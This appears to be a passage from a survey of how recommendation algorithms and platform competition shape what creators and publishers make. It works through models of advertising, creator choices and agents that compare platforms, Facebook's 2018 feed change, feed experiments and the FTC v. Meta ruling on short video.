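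The paper's conclusions about how much advertising the platforms choose are less reliable. It describes an equilibrium in which the leader sets its advertising level at 0.075 (for λ = 0.1), the rival shows no advertisements, and the leader takes the whole market. But the paper's own formulas give the leader only three quarters of users. The rival would earn nothing, so it would do better to raise its advertising level to about 0.056 and keep 8% of users. The leader would then gain by showing more advertisements, which would let the rival undercut it and take all the users. The formulas therefore suggest that the market would remain unstable, with no permanently dominant platform.

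The paper also uses the model to explain why EconSpark, a forum run by the American Economic Association, failed to displace Economics Job Market Rumors, an older and often toxic forum for economists. If toxic posts put users off as advertisements do, the older forum may not have been toxic enough to lose its size advantage. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure toxicity or track who left.

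Size doesn't always protect an incumbent, even without advertising. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2023) models users who join a platform only if they like enough of the posts there. If a disliked post bothers a user twice as much as a liked one pleases them, and the platform filters nothing, the user must like at least two thirds of other people's posts to join. If the feed hides half of the disliked posts, the user needs to like only half of what other people post. Each person who leaves takes their posts with them, which can lead others to leave.

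Dwork and colleagues find that, depending on the population, a large platform may be free to choose almost any moderation policy or may be highly vulnerable to a competitor whatever it does. Better personalisation doesn't necessarily help, because it can change who posts and so drive mainstream users away.

### An agent that compares platforms

A user whose software agent compares several platforms, as in Zheng and colleagues' model from the first section, avoids some of this lock-in. The researchers split the effect on users, compared with staying on their original platform, into two parts:

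net benefit = gain − distortion

The gain is how much better off the user would be with a choice of platforms and accurate descriptions. The distortion is how much of that gain the user loses because platforms exaggerate.

For example, suppose the original platform always offers an item worth 0.6 to the user, a second offers one worth 0.9, and a third offers one worth nothing. With accurate descriptions and slightly random choices (a temperature of 0.1), the user gets 0.886 on average, a gain of 0.286 over using only the original platform. If all three platforms describe their items as perfect, the agent can only choose at random, and the user gets 0.5 on average. The distortion is then 0.386, and the user is 0.1 worse off than with the original platform alone. Without the third platform, a random choice would give 0.75 on average, which is still more than the original platform's 0.6.

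Zheng and colleagues prove that if agents take descriptions at face value, it is an equilibrium for every platform to exaggerate as much as possible. A platform that toned down its claims would only lose users to its rivals.

Their remedy is for each agent to record how far each platform has overstated its items and subtract that amount from that platform's future claims. In the example, after the user has tried one item from each platform, an agent that relies on the latest evidence subtracts 0.4, 0.1 and 1. This gives the true values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0, even though all three platforms still claim perfect scores.

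The agent learns this only after the user consumes bad items, and each extra platform adds more of them. If exaggeration is steady and the agent relies on the latest evidence, the average distortion over T recommendations from n platforms is at most about n/T. In the example, 11 recommendations guarantee that the user is no worse off on average than on the original platform. With 27 more worthless platforms, the same guarantee requires about 107 recommendations.

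Exaggeration is harder to correct when it varies. The general limit on distortion adds a term, δ/(2ν), where δ is how much a platform's overstatement can vary and ν is the temperature. In the example, the guarantee fails once the overstatement can vary by about 0.06. A platform could exploit this by describing its items honestly for a while and then exaggerating.

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea in two simulated markets where platforms learned how much to exaggerate. In a market with artificial users and items, users without credibility records were worse off than on their original platform. With the records, they ended up 0.048 better off on average, though they were worse off after 64 rounds and about a third of them still were at the end.

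The other market used musical instruments from Amazon, divided among invented platforms. The best available item in this market was only 0.039 better than the original platform's, compared with 0.178 in the artificial market. Users lost more than that through randomness in their choices, so even accurate descriptions left them slightly worse off on average. The records reduced the distortion but didn't produce a clear benefit over the original platform. The simulation measured an item's value by how closely its text matched the user's profile, a measure that agreed poorly with actual ratings. When the researchers used a model trained on ratings instead, users benefited on average.

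In this model, each agent learns only from its own user. If agents pooled their records, they could probably spot exaggeration sooner. But each might then leave it to other agents to try unknown platforms, much as users free-ride on shared data in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model.

### Five creators and two platforms

Creators also have to choose a platform. In the toy example in the first section, five creators on one platform were enough to serve eight sports fans and two travel fans. Another invented example splits the same users evenly between two platforms, so that each has four sports fans and one travel fan. Users do not switch platforms, and each creator has to pick one platform and one topic.

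All five creators now make sports content, three on one platform and two on the other. Creators in the group of three get 4/3 users each, and those in the pair get 2 each. Switching to travel would bring a creator only 1 user, and moving from the more crowded platform to the other would still bring 4/3. Travel fans get nothing, although a planner could serve everybody with four creators. No equilibrium includes travel, because any travel creator could get at least 4/3 users by switching to sports.

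| Arrangement | What the five creators make | Users with something to watch |
|---|---|---|
| One platform | 4 sports, 1 travel | 10 |
| Two platforms, each creator on one | 5 sports | 8 |
| Two platforms, each creator on both | 4 sports, 1 travel | 10 |
| Two platforms, each creator on one, travel fans on both | 4 sports, 1 travel | 10 |

The split halves the audience for travel on each platform, so it takes ten creators instead of five to be sure of serving everyone. If creators can post the same video to both platforms, they again face a combined audience of eight sports fans and two travel fans, and the loss disappears. It also disappears if the two travel fans use both platforms, because a travel creator on either one can reach both fans.

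### Rankings and multi-homing creators together

The illustration leaves out the platforms' own choices. Very few models include both rival platforms that choose their rankings and creators who choose what to make and where to post it. *Content-hosting platforms* (Casner and Teh, 2022) comes closest. In its model, two platforms each decide whether to recommend content, sell memberships for creators' exclusive content, or do both. Creators can join both platforms but make only one kind of content, either broad or niche. Broad content is more likely to suit any given viewer, but viewers who like niche content will pay more for exclusive extras.

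A creator chooses λ, the probability that a viewer likes its content, to maximise

λ^(1 + r) × (advertising income per viewer + income from exclusive content per viewer)

where r is how strongly the ranking favours broad content. Suppose a creator earns 0.2 per viewer from advertising and 1 − λ from exclusive content. The best choice of λ is 60% if the ranking ignores breadth (r = 0), 80% at r = 1 and 90% at r = 2. If a platform takes half of the income from exclusive content, the best choice at r = 1 rises from 80% to 93%, because niche content now pays less.

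A monopolist that earns commission on exclusive content may favour broad content less strongly in its ranking, so that creators keep making the niche content it profits from. Two competing platforms that both recommend content can't do this without losing viewers, who search wherever they are most likely to find something they like. If both also sold memberships, they would undercut each other's commissions, and creators would shift towards niche content, shrinking the audience for advertisements. One platform therefore sticks to recommendations. Casner and Teh conclude that competition makes content at least as broad as under monopoly, provided that the ranking can favour breadth strongly enough.

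Broad free content isn't bad for viewers in this model. Creators charge the full value of their exclusive content, so viewers benefit only from the free content, and they find something they like sooner when it is broad. But the model assumes every viewer has the same chance of liking a given item, so it leaves out viewers like the travel fans, whom broad content might never suit.

In other models, platforms make choices besides how to rank content. In *Content Exclusivity on Advertising Revenue–Sharing Platforms*, two platforms compete for content providers by sharing advertising revenue, and can require them to post nowhere else. Exclusive contracts make the platforms worse off when consumers place a high value on additional content, but can benefit both platforms and providers when that value is moderate. In the illustration above, such contracts would bring back the loss for travel fans.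 In *Content Quality Assurance on Media Platforms with User-Generated Content* (2023), users can be on one platform or both, and the platforms choose their advertising levels and whether to invest in checking quality.

Models in which creators can leave usually have only one platform. Dean and colleagues' survey describes several in which creators quit after getting too little exposure or engagement for too long. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets users leave as well. Suppose two creators each need five viewers to stay. Six users slightly prefer creator A but would accept B, and four will accept only B. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, B gets four viewers and leaves, and those four users leave too. If it shows B to one of A's viewers instead, each creator has five viewers and everyone stays.

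Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that an algorithm that ignores creators' departures can produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible engagement. When both users and creators can leave, even getting within a fixed factor of the best is computationally hard. A rival platform would make departures more damaging, since creator B and its four fans could all move there.

### What happened when Twitch grew

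Posting to both platforms solves the problem in the illustration only if creators put in as much effort as before. Platform Papers' *Pledge Your Allegiance?* describes research by Abolfathi on gaming channels, some of which used both YouTube and the live-streaming service Twitch. When Twitch was still a niche service, channels on both platforms produced more content than the rest and did better. In 2016, Amazon linked Twitch to its Prime subscription, which exposed Twitch to more than 60 million Prime members and made it a more direct competitor to YouTube.

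Abolfathi followed about 2,000 channels and compared how those on both platforms and those on only one changed. Channels on both cut their output by roughly 10% and lost more subscribers than channels on one. The same pattern appeared on Twitch, so they hadn't simply moved from one service to the other. Abolfathi argues that creators on a single platform have a reason to work harder when a rival threatens it, while creators on both have less reason to care which platform wins.

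The study measured how much the channels produced, but not whether they changed topics. In the illustration, if all five creators cut output by 10%, their shares of the audience would stay the same, so the cut wouldn't affect who gets served. But if one creator quit, the other four might all make sports content, even while posting to both platforms.

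## How producers responded to Facebook's 2018 feed change and to feed experiments

Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is probably the best-known case of producers saying that a ranking system had changed what they made. Most of the evidence is testimony, some of it from people who had a commercial or political stake in the matter.

### What Facebook reweighted

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over professionally made content. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describe the points Facebook used to measure those interactions:

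| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The list of point values doesn't distinguish between comments that praise a post and comments that attack it. That year, the publisher BuzzFeed posted a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If a quarter of those comments counted as significant, that quarter would have earned the same number of points as 120,000 likes, before any multipliers.

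Zuckerberg said that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. Internal documents show that Facebook was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. In tests in August 2018, time spent was down, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In surveys that summer, however, many users said their feeds had got worse.

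### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive content was going viral while posts about self-care and animals did poorly. He also mentioned junk science and gross images, and said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed depended heavily on Facebook, and its traffic in the first half of 2018 was 13% lower than in the previous six months, so Peretti had a commercial reason to want the feed change undone. He described an incentive, but not how much BuzzFeed's output changed.

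The only figure for a change in content is an estimate from one Polish party's social media team. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that the team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and that it blamed the algorithm change. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Gizmodo's directory of internal Facebook documents includes one titled "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithmic Change".

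These accounts fit the theory of gaming well, since the parties say they disliked the content but made it because it spread. But the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for attacks it would have made anyway. Poland also held local elections in October 2018 and was about to hold European ones, and campaigns often turn negative. A stronger test would classify the party's posts before and after the change and compare them with its posts on a platform that hadn't changed its ranking.

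Hagey and Horwitz cite research by Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. This evidence is weaker still, because the period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017, before Facebook changed the feed.

### What Facebook found, and what it said in public

Facebook's data scientists took the complaints seriously. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. They then focused on a component called "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it.

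In early tests, weakening this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. According to an internal memo from that April, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but wouldn't launch it if it reduced engagement by much. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

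Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. This was reasonable, but it didn't address what Peretti and the parties had said, which was that the ranking changed which posts were worth writing. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding this when he said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

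### What outside researchers measured

Publishers expected the 2018 change to cut their traffic. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, compared how many visits 136 news sites received from Facebook and from Twitter, and found no detectable effect in the two months after the change. They estimated a fall of about 4%, but the margin of error runs from a 19% fall to a 14% rise, so a substantial loss is still possible.

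Facebook had made a less publicised change in December 2017, demoting posts that beg for likes, shares or comments. Its referrals to news sites then fell by 14% relative to Twitter's, although this result is only weakly significant. Newer sites lost more, and some evidence suggests that sites with better search optimisation recovered faster. Their faster recovery suggests that some publishers knew how to adapt, but referral data can't show what they did differently.

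Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, studied the pages of more than a thousand local parties in the United States. Near the end of 2018, Republican pages began to get far more comments, shares and reactions than Democratic ones, and the same thing didn't happen on Twitter. An interview with the researchers by Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, gives the number of times people shared the parties' posts:

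| January to June | Democratic posts | Republican posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 222,297 | 150,862 |
| 2019 | 800,659 | 1,684,586 |

Shares of Democratic posts rose 3.6-fold and shares of Republican posts 11-fold, although Democratic parties posted more often in 2019. The researchers used a statistical model to find when the break happened, and the timing matched the algorithm changes described in the leaked documents. They couldn't observe the algorithm itself, so they can't show that it caused the break.

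The counts also measure what audiences did with the posts, not what the parties wrote. Republicans may have responded by learning to write posts that people share, or Facebook may have shown the same sort of Republican post to more people, which would not be a response by producers.

### Why ordinary A/B tests miss the response

In an A/B test, a platform tries a new ranking on a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. As earlier sections explained, a small test gives creators little reason to adapt, and a platform can't easily split creators into test groups of their own.

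Suppose a publisher can write a calm or an angry version of each story. Under the old ranking, the calm version reaches 100 of every 1,000 followers and the angry one reaches 90. Under the new ranking, the calm version reaches 60 and the angry one 180.

| Users on the new ranking | Calm version's reach | Angry version's reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 |
| 1% | 99.6 | 90.9 |
| 10% | 96 | 99 |
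| 100% | 60 | 180 |

The publisher does better with calm stories until about 8% of users have the new ranking. A test on 1% of users therefore includes only calm stories, and the platform learns nothing about the angry stories the publisher will run after the launch.

A bigger test doesn't solve the problem. If the test covers 10% of users, the publisher switches to angry stories, but it writes one version for everybody, so users on the old ranking get the angry stories too. Comparing the two groups then shows how each ranking treats angry stories, but not whether the new ranking led the publisher to write them. To measure that, the platform needs a design like Yao and colleagues' live test, which paired groups of creators with groups of users.

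Hron and colleagues point out that producers often adapt only after a delay, which adds to the difficulty. Peretti wrote to Facebook at least eight months after Zuckerberg's announcement, and the break in the local parties' data came nearly a year after it. Neither date shows exactly when producers adapted, but a test lasting a few weeks could easily have ended before they did.

The same limit applies to the largest academic experiments on feeds. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for three months. The changes greatly affected what people saw and how much they engaged, but had no notable effect on their political attitudes, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Publishers and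 politicians were still writing for the ordinary feed that everyone else had. The result is therefore good evidence of what happens when a platform rearranges existing posts for some of its users, but much weaker evidence of what would happen after a platform-wide change, when the posts might also differ.

### Print headlines as a comparison

When a platform changes the feed for everyone, researchers need a comparison that the feed doesn't affect. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) uses print, comparing the online and print headlines of the same articles at eleven major US newspapers from 2017 to 2024. It measures slant by how much the headlines use phrases typical of one party in Congress. Online headlines were more negative than print ones and generally more liberal, except at The Wall Street Journal, where they were more conservative.

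On July 19, 2022, Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in the feed, partly by putting less weight on comments and shares. Newspapers' online headlines quickly moved closer to their print headlines in slant, though not in emotional tone. This is much better evidence of a producer response than anything from 2018, because the print and online versions contain the same article and only the headline differs. Newspapers may have reacted quickly because headlines are very easy to change and many newsrooms employ people to tailor stories to platforms.

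Shen then estimates a model of readers, the algorithm and newspapers. It implies that Facebook's ranking nearly tripled the reward for slant compared with what readers' own tastes would have given, and that removing this boost would close about 90% of the gap in slant between print and online headlines. If a newspaper's print slant were 1.0 and its online slant 1.2, removing the boost would lower the online figure to 1.02.

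The size of that effect is less certain than its direction, because the model assumes that newspapers choose the slant of their posts to win recommendations. Facebook was also becoming less useful to newspapers in general. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts from 40 news organisations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to non-news pages rose. Some newspapers may have stopped putting effort into headlines for Facebook, although one might then expect the headlines' emotional tone to have moved towards print as well.

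### More exposure, more videos

Yao and colleagues justified their model of how often creators post by citing two experiments on large video platforms. Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed the first in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, using data on about 960,000 creators with fewer than 1,000 followers each. For two weeks in 2022, the platform ranked videos from a random half of these creators higher, which gave that half 266% more exposure than the other.

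The boosted creators uploaded 5.9% more videos and gained almost four times as many new followers. Those who posted did so on 2.9% more days and replied more often to comments on their own videos. Their videos weren't longer than other creators', and their likes and comments per view didn't change significantly. Hu and colleagues treat those rates as measures of quality, but the rates measure engagement, so they wouldn't reveal a shift towards clickbait.

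The response is small for such a large boost, and a platform couldn't give one to every creator. Viewers have limited time, so more exposure for one creator means less for others. The boosted group made up less than 0.3% of the platform's creators, so the experiment didn't show the loss to other creators. In a separate experiment on viewers, removing half of small creators' videos from the pool of candidates raised average watch time by 0.33%, though the most active viewers watched less.

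The boost also applied to whatever a creator made, whereas Facebook's 2018 change altered which posts did well. That is a different incentive and could have a much larger effect on content. But creators don't follow every such incentive. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, surveyed 584 creators about how they would handle hateful comments. The creators thought replying would help them most with the algorithm, but this belief didn't predict what they said they would do, while safety and their public image did.

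### When viewers are also producers

*The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, reports the second experiment, which randomised viewers. For eight days in January 2021, a video platform hid a random 15% of its most popular creators from some users. The creators recommended to those users were about 26% less popular on average. Among users who had recently both watched and uploaded videos, treated users watched 1.3% less and uploaded 2.7% more. Their new videos were about as engaging as other users', even over the following two years.

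Zeng and colleagues suggest that people who watched less had more time to make videos, or that seeing less popular creators made success look more attainable. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, the users reacted to what they saw, because the platform hadn't changed how it ranked their own videos. The popular creators the platform hid may have reacted to losing viewers, but comparing groups of viewers can't detect that.

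Yao and colleagues also report that on Instagram, groups of creators who get more traffic post more often, and that sending more traffic to popular creators often reduces engagement from less prominent ones. They give no figures because of a non-disclosure agreement.

### Hiding toxic posts

In the browser-extension experiment discussed earlier, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also recorded what the 742 participants wrote on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. One of the researchers explains in ProMarket that the extension gave each post and comment a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and hid those scoring 0.2 or more, meaning that at least two in ten people would probably find them rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. It never hid anything the participants had written themselves.

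Over six weeks, a combined index of engagement fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. The effect was strongest on Facebook and weakest on YouTube. Participants' own posts became significantly less toxic, though the ProMarket article doesn't give the size of that drop. The mix of topics in their feeds hardly changed, so the extension hadn't simply removed political content.

The platforms' algorithms kept selecting as much toxic content for these participants as for the others, and a hostile post could still get as much attention as before. The participants apparently wrote less toxic posts because they had seen fewer toxic ones, which may have given them less to be angry about or fewer insults to answer.

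If a platform filtered everyone's feed, the effect could build on itself. Suppose that every 10% cut in the toxicity people see leads them to write posts that are 2% less toxic. Those posts then appear in other people's feeds, and an initial cut of 10% eventually becomes 12.5%. Filtering on that scale would also reduce the reach of publishers and parties that rely on outrage, giving them a reason to write something else. The experiment couldn't measure that response, because hiding a post in a few hundred browsers barely affects how far it spreads.

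## The spread of short video across TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Facebook

Platforms copy what works, as publishers do. Between 2018 and 2025, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube all added short-video feeds that closely resemble TikTok's, and on Instagram and Facebook these videos have largely replaced posts from friends.

The fullest public account of the change comes from an antitrust case. In 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, alleging that it had protected a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014. Meta replied that its apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Meta's defence depended on the apps being alike, so its executives had reason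 to stress their similarities. But much of the evidence consists of usage data and documents that the companies produced for their own purposes.

### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018. Its For You feed predicts which video a user will most want to see next, whether or not the user knows the person who made it. Instagram added its own version, Reels, in 2020. Facebook added Reels in 2021, the same year YouTube brought Shorts to the United States.

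For much of the 2010s, Facebook and Instagram mainly showed people their friends' posts. The figures below are for American users in January 2025 and show changes over roughly the previous two years.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Change in that share | Down by almost a quarter | Down by more than a third |
| Change in the share of time spent on Reels | More than doubled | More than tripled |
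| Friends' original posts as a share of the main feed | Under 15% | 5% |

Americans now spend most of their Instagram time on Reels, which is also the most-used part of Facebook.

TikTok has also become more like Meta's apps, but much less than they have become like TikTok. It lets users message each other, import their contacts and watch a separate feed of friends' videos. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that TikTok and Instagram had "met in the middle", but a TikTok executive estimated that fewer than 10% of users import their contacts, and the friends' feed accounts for only about 1% of time spent on the app.

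Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all added stories, posts that disappear after a day, after Snapchat popularised them. The copying is especially close in short video. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and Shorts are "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable" to use. Creators often post the same video to all four apps, so a user who switches may find the same content.

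### Where people go when an app is missing

Apps can look alike without taking users' time from one another. Outages and bans help test whether they compete, because they show how people spend their time when one app suddenly becomes unavailable.

| Event | What users did |
|---|---|
| YouTube went down for 90 minutes, 2018 | Spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| India banned TikTok, 2020 | Spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram nine months later |
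| Meta's apps went down for several hours, 2021 | Turned most to TikTok, then YouTube |
| TikTok went offline in the US for half a day, 2025 | Spent 58–72% more time on Instagram and 10–12% more on Facebook |

The Indian ban is the only one of these events that lasted long enough for people to form new habits. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, compared India with a weighted average of other countries where usage had followed the same pattern before the ban. In those countries, time on Facebook didn't change over the nine months and time on Instagram rose by about 25%. The ban therefore seems to have roughly doubled Instagram use. Part of that increase may have come from Reels, which Instagram launched in the same year.

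List also ran an experiment with 6,000 people. He offered some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they cut it by about two thirds. YouTube gained more of the freed time than any other app. But people already spent a lot of time on YouTube, so List divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of phone use before the payments began. For example, an app that had 10% of phone use and gained 20% of the freed time would score 2. A score well above 1 suggests that people see the app as a particularly good replacement.

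| Replacement | Score when people used Facebook less | Score when people used Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's other app | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

By this measure, the best replacement for Facebook is Instagram, which Facebook's owner, Meta, bought. TikTok and YouTube also compete with Facebook for users' time, but less closely.

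An independent experiment found less switching between apps. In *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2022) tracked the phone use of 410 people, recruited mostly through university laboratories, for five weeks. For one or two of those weeks, parental-control software blocked either Instagram or YouTube. People who lost Instagram spent 22.7% more time on other social apps and about 10% more on communication apps, though the second result is only marginally significant. People who lost YouTube spent 15.1% more time on social apps and no more on other entertainment apps.

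Much of the time freed by the block didn't go to similar apps. Participants had spent about an hour a day on social apps, roughly half of it on Instagram, so the 22.7% increase in their use of other social apps was about seven minutes a day, or a quarter of the time freed. Total phone use fell, and the published version of the study, *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2025), reports substantial switching to activities that don't involve a screen. Aridor concludes that Meta's competitors include more apps than the FTC claimed but fewer than Meta did. The experiment blocked the app for individuals while their friends kept using it, so a longer shutdown affecting everyone could move more people to rival apps.

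### What the outages can't show

Six economists who want an appeals court to overturn the ruling argue that the lower court misread this evidence (Salop, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal*). A person whose electricity fails on a hot day might go to an air-conditioned cinema, they write, but that doesn't mean cinemas limit what an electricity company can charge. Similarly, people who can't open Instagram will do something else with the time, but they might not leave if Instagram became slightly worse.

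A second objection is that Meta may already have had a monopoly at the starting point. If so, it would have made its apps as unpleasant as users would tolerate, for instance by adding advertisements. Users would then be close to leaving, and many products would look like good alternatives even if they couldn't have kept the apps from getting worse. Economists call the mistake of treating such products as evidence against a monopoly the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about the packaging material.

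Boasberg acknowledged that none of the experiments tested a small, lasting drop in quality. He still found the pattern convincing, partly because Meta had spent billions of dollars responding to TikTok. He also thought that advertisements were too minor a nuisance to distort the results, since Facebook users who saw none spent only 7% more time there. Salop and colleagues argue from the same figure that a company with monopoly power would have good reason to keep advertisements if removing them adds so little use.

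The economists' objections matter more to whether Meta is a monopoly than to whether these apps compete for time. A platform can gain from copying a rival's feed even if it faces little pressure over advertising or privacy. TikTok can take an hour of someone's time from Instagram without giving them another place to share photos with their family.

The FTC has appealed, arguing that it only had to prove Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, which would make TikTok's growth after 2020 irrelevant (MediaPost, *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*). Meta's August 2026 response emphasises how little of the content in its feeds now comes from friends (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026).

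### Did rivalry cause the change?

Meta was losing users' time to TikTok before it launched Reels. By 2021, it estimated that TikTok had reduced the time active users spent on Facebook by 4–7%, and by 17–26% among those who had downloaded TikTok. One executive testified that Mosseri had to begin monthly leadership dinners with Mark Zuckerberg by reporting on TikTok's growth and the progress of Reels. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024.

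Other changes would have pushed the apps towards recommended video even without TikTok. The share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, mobile data became fast and cheap enough for people to watch video anywhere, and recommendation algorithms improved. People also posted less in public and sent more private messages, and many no longer cared to hear from the friends on their lists. According to internal Instagram documents, the feed showed few friends' posts mainly because there were few to show, rather than because of the ranking.

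Meta also had evidence that Reels would increase the time people spent on Instagram. When it gave Reels to most users and withheld them from a control group, those with Reels spent 48% more time on the app. A monopolist would have found an increase attractive too, but it would have gained less than 48%, because users probably took some of the extra time from TikTok.

Suppose a user spends 30 minutes a day on Instagram, and Instagram earns one cent per minute. After Instagram adds Reels, the user spends 20 minutes on the older features and 24 on Reels, which earns half a cent per minute because it shows fewer advertisements. Instagram's revenue rises from 30 cents to 32. If 8 of the 14 extra minutes came from TikTok, which also earns half a cent per minute, TikTok loses 4 cents. A company that owned both apps would therefore lose 2 cents by adding Reels. But if every minute on both apps eventually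 earned a full cent, the same company would gain 6 cents.

In this example, rivalry makes Instagram add Reels sooner, but a common owner would also add it once the format earned enough. What actually happened looks similar. Reels carried fewer advertisements at first, and TikTok estimated that the shift would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. But Meta may not have been acting only in self-defence, since it had also introduced its mobile app and stories with few advertisements and added more later.

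A better test would be a country where Meta never faced TikTok. India comes closest, having banned TikTok in 2020, but Meta's apps are the same everywhere, so Indians still used a product designed with TikTok in mind. Most plausibly, better phones and algorithms made recommended video attractive to every platform, and TikTok determined how quickly Meta adopted it and how closely Meta copied the format.

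The ruling may give dominant companies another reason to copy rivals. Salop and colleagues warn that a monopolist could expand into a neighbouring market where it faces strong competition, then argue that the two markets are one. Under that approach, looking more like a rival would itself give the monopolist some legal protection.

### Does watching more make people better off?

Boasberg found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years earlier. He saw the shift to Reels as Meta giving customers what they wanted. He relied mainly on how people behaved, which he trusted more than surveys in which they asked for more posts from friends.

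In the Reels experiment, users with Reels opened Instagram just over 10% more often and spent 48% more time there, so their average visit must have been about a third longer. Most of the extra time came from these longer visits. If impulse can prolong a visit, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer visits are weaker evidence of a benefit than more frequent ones. Users with Reels were also about 5% less likely to stop using Instagram, which suggests that many valued the feature. But someone may open an app more often out of habit, or because friends keep sending videos from it.

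Facebook also tried showing some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Time on the app barely changed in either group. Boasberg took this as a sign that users don't really want more friends' posts, but the result fits the surveys just as well, since people could enjoy a feed more without spending any longer on it. If so, Meta could have made users happier without reducing viewing time, and it wouldn't have seen the improvement in its data on time spent.

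Meta asks users whether its apps are good for the world and how satisfied they are, and the scores have fallen over the years. Its head of research testified that the scores mostly reflect news coverage. They also differ widely between countries where the apps are identical, so Boasberg had good reason not to treat them as a measure of the apps' quality. That leaves no reliable direct measure of whether users' lives improved.

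Meta's internal research on young users' well-being may be more informative. Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reports that Washington, D.C.'s highest court declined to overturn orders requiring Meta to disclose certain communications about that research.

### Users who wish the app didn't exist

Someone can also choose to use an app, with no lapse of self-control, and still be worse off because the app exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this for TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments that gave college students real incentives.

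Economists often value a free app by asking how much a person would have to be paid to give it up, assuming everyone else keeps using it. If being the only one without TikTok is unpleasant, that amount includes compensation for being left out, a harm that exists only because other people use the app.

Suppose each student's well-being would be 0 without the app and is −5 when everyone uses it. A student who quits alone misses the jokes and conversations and falls to −20. Each student would need compensation worth 15 to quit alone, so by the standard measure, the app provides a benefit of 15 per person, even though everyone would be better off by 5 if it disappeared.

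Bursztyn and colleagues found that welfare from the two platforms was positive on the standard measure but negative once they accounted for the harm to non-users. They call this a product market trap, in which active users would prefer the product not to exist. The same four economists wrote the Hamilton Project policy brief mentioned earlier.

The result might not apply beyond college students. They see one another every day, so being left out may hurt them more than it would hurt a 50-year-old who watches repair videos. A student might also want TikTok gone because of its effects on younger children or politics. Those effects are a legitimate reason to oppose the app, but they aren't a loss to the student who uses it.

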